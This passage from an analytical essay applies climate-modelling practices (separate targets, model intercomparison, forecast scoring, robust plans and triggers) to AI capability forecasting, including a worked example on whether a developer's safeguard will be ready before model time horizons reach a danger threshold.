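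McLaren, Tyfield and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond “Net-Zero”*, propose separate targets, timetables and accounts for emissions cuts and carbon removal. The experts they interviewed said that net emissions curves had hidden the removal taking place before net zero, so removal looked like a problem for after 2050. The proposal came from interviews and group discussions with 80 people from nine countries, and every group suggested or broadly supported it. However, the scenarios the groups discussed already included ways in which removal might discourage cuts, which probably made the idea more appealing.

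McLaren and colleagues also give some evidence for this worry. At a United Nations meeting in March 2019, the American and Saudi delegations objected to wording that said such technologies should not replace faster emissions cuts. Their objection shows that some governments wanted removal as a substitute, but not that they cut emissions less because of it.

The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, has since advised countries to set separate targets in their long-term strategies, and Lamb (2024) similarly calls for transparent removal targets under the UN climate convention. McLaren and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of separate targets. Companies might invest less in removal if they could not use it to offset their emissions, and BECCS and restored habitats would be harder to account for because they both emit and remove CO2. Separate targets also don't make removal any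 more likely to happen.

An AI developer could similarly report the safeguards it already has separately from those it expects to have later. Anthropic's roadmap lists future goals with dates. But the company's overall rating of misalignment risk as "low" did not show how much it depended on the models' limited abilities, which METR considered the main reason for it. The comparison with CO2 is imperfect because alignment tests, monitoring and limited ability have no common unit, so nobody can add them up.

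### Comparing models and scoring forecasts

Models may disagree because of their inputs or their equations. Climate researchers separate these causes by running several models with the same population, economic growth and carbon budget. Guivarch and colleagues describe this as a way to explore structural uncertainty, since the remaining differences mostly come from how each team built its model.

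In the fifth IPCC report, the estimated cost of stabilising greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million ranged from 3% to 11% of world output in 2100. Gambhir and colleagues also found that models often used different data for their starting year, usually around 2010. If a model starts with too little energy demand, later emissions cuts look easier than they are. Researchers comparing models need to check this starting data before drawing conclusions from the equations.

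AI forecasting has no regular programme of this kind. The closest example is from the AI Futures Project, which compared its old and new models and traced a five-year difference in their forecast dates to four changes. Independent teams could do the same with the AI Futures Model and METR's simpler one by running both with the same growth in compute and the same current level of automation.

Researchers also need to compare past forecasts with events, because models that agree can still be wrong. Guivarch and colleagues mention a study that used the past errors of American energy scenarios to estimate how uncertain current ones are. If ten-year forecasts have typically been off by 30%, for example, a new ten-year forecast should have a range at least that wide.

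AI forecasters have started to check past predictions against outcomes. Todd has reviewed recent predictions, and the *AI 2027* forecasters have graded their own scenario. But nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI, and Sarma and colleagues warn that accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to such forecasts. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

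The tests used for scoring also soon stop being useful. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, close to the expert level of about 90%. After that, most leading models had similar scores, so the test was little help in measuring further progress.

### Asking who chose the assumptions

Saltelli and colleagues argue that a model's results partly reflect the interests, training and biases of the people who built it. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, used a shoreline erosion model to help justify beach protection projects. The model could not realistically predict how waves erode a beach or how well adding sand would work, and people could easily adjust it to make a project look worthwhile.

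"Five ways to ensure that models serve society: a manifesto" calls on modellers to involve the people affected, state the values behind their choices and explain in plain language how different assumptions lead to different conclusions. Its 22 co-authors include participants in the disputes over climate modelling, such as Roger Pielke Jr., a prominent critic of how climate scientists have used the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5.

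A few personal judgements can move the date in an AI forecast by months or years. When Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, he published the change and his reason for it, so others could disagree. Anthropic disclosed less when it declared its automated research threshold met without identifying the future models it had in mind. For each influential input, forecasters could list who chose the value, whether it came from data or judgement, and what value a well-informed critic would use.

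The Centre for Future Generations excluded people with direct industry ties from its expert group to limit commercial influence. This is sensible, but an interested party can still be right. In Todd's scoring, company leaders were more accurate than superforecasters, despite having more to gain from high expectations. Knowing who chose a number gives readers a reason to check it, but they still have to compare it with evidence.

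### Robust plans and triggers

If nobody can say which forecast is right, a government can choose a plan that does reasonably well under many of them. It can compare plans by regret, the difference between a plan's outcome in a given future and the outcome of the best plan for that future. A robust plan keeps the largest regret small, even if it is not the best plan in any single future. This comparison does not require probabilities, but someone still has to decide which futures to include.

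A plan can also change as evidence arrives. Sarma and colleagues make eight recommendations in their review for RAND. In three of them, they advise decision-makers to use forecasts to prepare for a range of scenarios, set triggers for revising their plans, and ask how their own decisions would change the outcome. The other five aim to improve the evidence with forecasters from more disciplines, independent checks of influential models, capability tests run outside the AI companies, faster monitoring, and better records of how much AI research is done by AI.

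They also match actions to different kinds of evidence. Safety and security measures should respond to what AI can do, and employment policy should respond to observed job losses. Investment in innovation should continue whatever the timelines. A government that waited for job losses before improving security could act years too late.

Good triggers are hard to design. One of RAND's triggers is AI completing several-week software projects unaided. At METR's current rate, the 50% time horizon would grow from 27 hours to 80, or two working weeks, in less than six months. However, succeeding half the time is a weak standard for "completing" a project. Another trigger is the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. OpenAI's figure of 46% seems close, but it covers only tasks that take people two to four hours, so it doesn't establish whether the trigger has been met.

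Triggers that rely on people's impressions can also mislead. Sarma and colleagues cite an early 2025 trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. They concede that if powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s, there may be little time to wait for evidence before the most important decisions.

### A worked example

The following illustration combines several of these practices. The safety goal and the level of danger are invented.

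Suppose the best models have a 50% time horizon of 27 hours, and a developer thinks models with a horizon of 167 hours, about a working month, will need a new safeguard. The developer aims to finish it in 12 months. The horizon has to double 2.6 times to reach 167 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, METR's recent figure, models reach that horizon in 9.5 months and the safeguard is two and a half months late. If each doubling takes 7 months, roughly the long-run average, they reach it in 18.4 months and the safeguard is ready more than six months early.

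Now add two more uncertainties. The safety goal may slip by *s* months, and a breakthrough may suddenly multiply the time horizon by *j*. With a doubling time of *d* months, the time to spare is:

margin = d · log₂(167 / (27 · j)) − (12 + s)

The table uses a six-month slip and a jump of 1.5 times. A six-month slip is plausible because Anthropic moved one of its goals by four and a half months.

| Slip in the goal | Jump in capability | 3.6-month doubling | 7-month doubling |
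|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.5 months late | 6.4 months early |
| 6 months | None | 8.5 months late | 0.4 months early |
| None | 1.5 times | 4.6 months late | 2.3 months early |
| 6 months | 1.5 times | 10.6 months late | 3.7 months late |

In most cases, the doubling time determines whether the safeguard is late. At 3.6 months it is always late, and at 7 months it is late only if the goal slips and capability also jumps. An analyst who started from 7 months and tested the slip and the jump separately would wrongly conclude that the plan would still work if both happened.

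With no slip and no jump, the safeguard is on time only if each doubling takes at least 4.6 months. METR's measurements from March 2025 to November 2026 imply an average of about 4.2 months, so the developer should expect to be late unless progress slows.

A trigger for starting the safety work would not help, because at a 3.6-month doubling time, 12 months of work would have to begin when the horizon is 17 hours, which the best models have already passed. A warning after three months would be unreliable. The horizon would then be 36 hours at the slower rate and 48 at the faster one, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to tell the two apart.

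A better trigger would depend on whether the safeguard is ready. The developer could decide not to use any model with a measured horizon above 73 hours, even internally, until the safeguard has passed an independent test. The limit is lower than 167 hours because ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests measured horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. With no slip or jump, the developer would wait 6.8 months at the faster rate. At the slower rate, the safeguard would have been ready in time without the limit, but the developer would still wait two months because it couldn't know the doubling time in advance.

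If the goal is delayed, the wait gets longer. The rule could still fail if capability jumped from below 73 hours to above 167 between two tests, or if the developer abandoned it under pressure. Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause in February 2026, so the second possibility is realistic.

### Wide ranges and shared errors

A wide range of forecasts justifies waiting only if waiting works out well across most of the range. In the worked example, carrying on as planned leaves the safeguard late in five of the eight cases, while using the trigger means losing two months in the most favourable one. Waiting for a better estimate of the doubling time would use up the months that the safety work needs. One objection is that wide ranges give governments an excuse to do nothing, since a minister who wants to wait can choose 2049 when forecasts run from 2028 to 2049. But a minister can also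 choose a convenient forecast when experts each publish a single date, and will then have less idea of what could go wrong.

Saltelli and colleagues add that hiding uncertainty damages trust and lets politicians shift responsibility onto models. They support this with examples but do not test whether officials make better decisions when they see ranges. Ranges are probably most useful alongside a comparison of the available choices.

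The objection that large ensembles can share the same structural error is harder to answer. Every IAM projection that Way and colleagues collected was too pessimistic about solar costs, and running the same models more times would not have corrected this. AI forecasts have a similar problem. METR built its simpler timelines model from the AI Futures Model, and the Centre for Future Generations' experts included Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson, who had all built influential models themselves. Because these sources overlap, agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

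Planners can partly protect themselves by adding methods that do not share the suspect assumption, as the AI Futures Project did when it began to forecast from company revenue as well as time horizons. They should also treat an ensemble's range as the minimum uncertainty, and base some safeguards on observations that don't depend on a forecast. The 73-hour limit in the worked example can be applied without knowing the doubling time, but it assumes that time horizons measure the dangerous ability. If a model with a 30-hour horizon could do the same harm, every case in the table would be wrong for the same reason, and varying the doubling time, the slip and the jump would not reveal the error.
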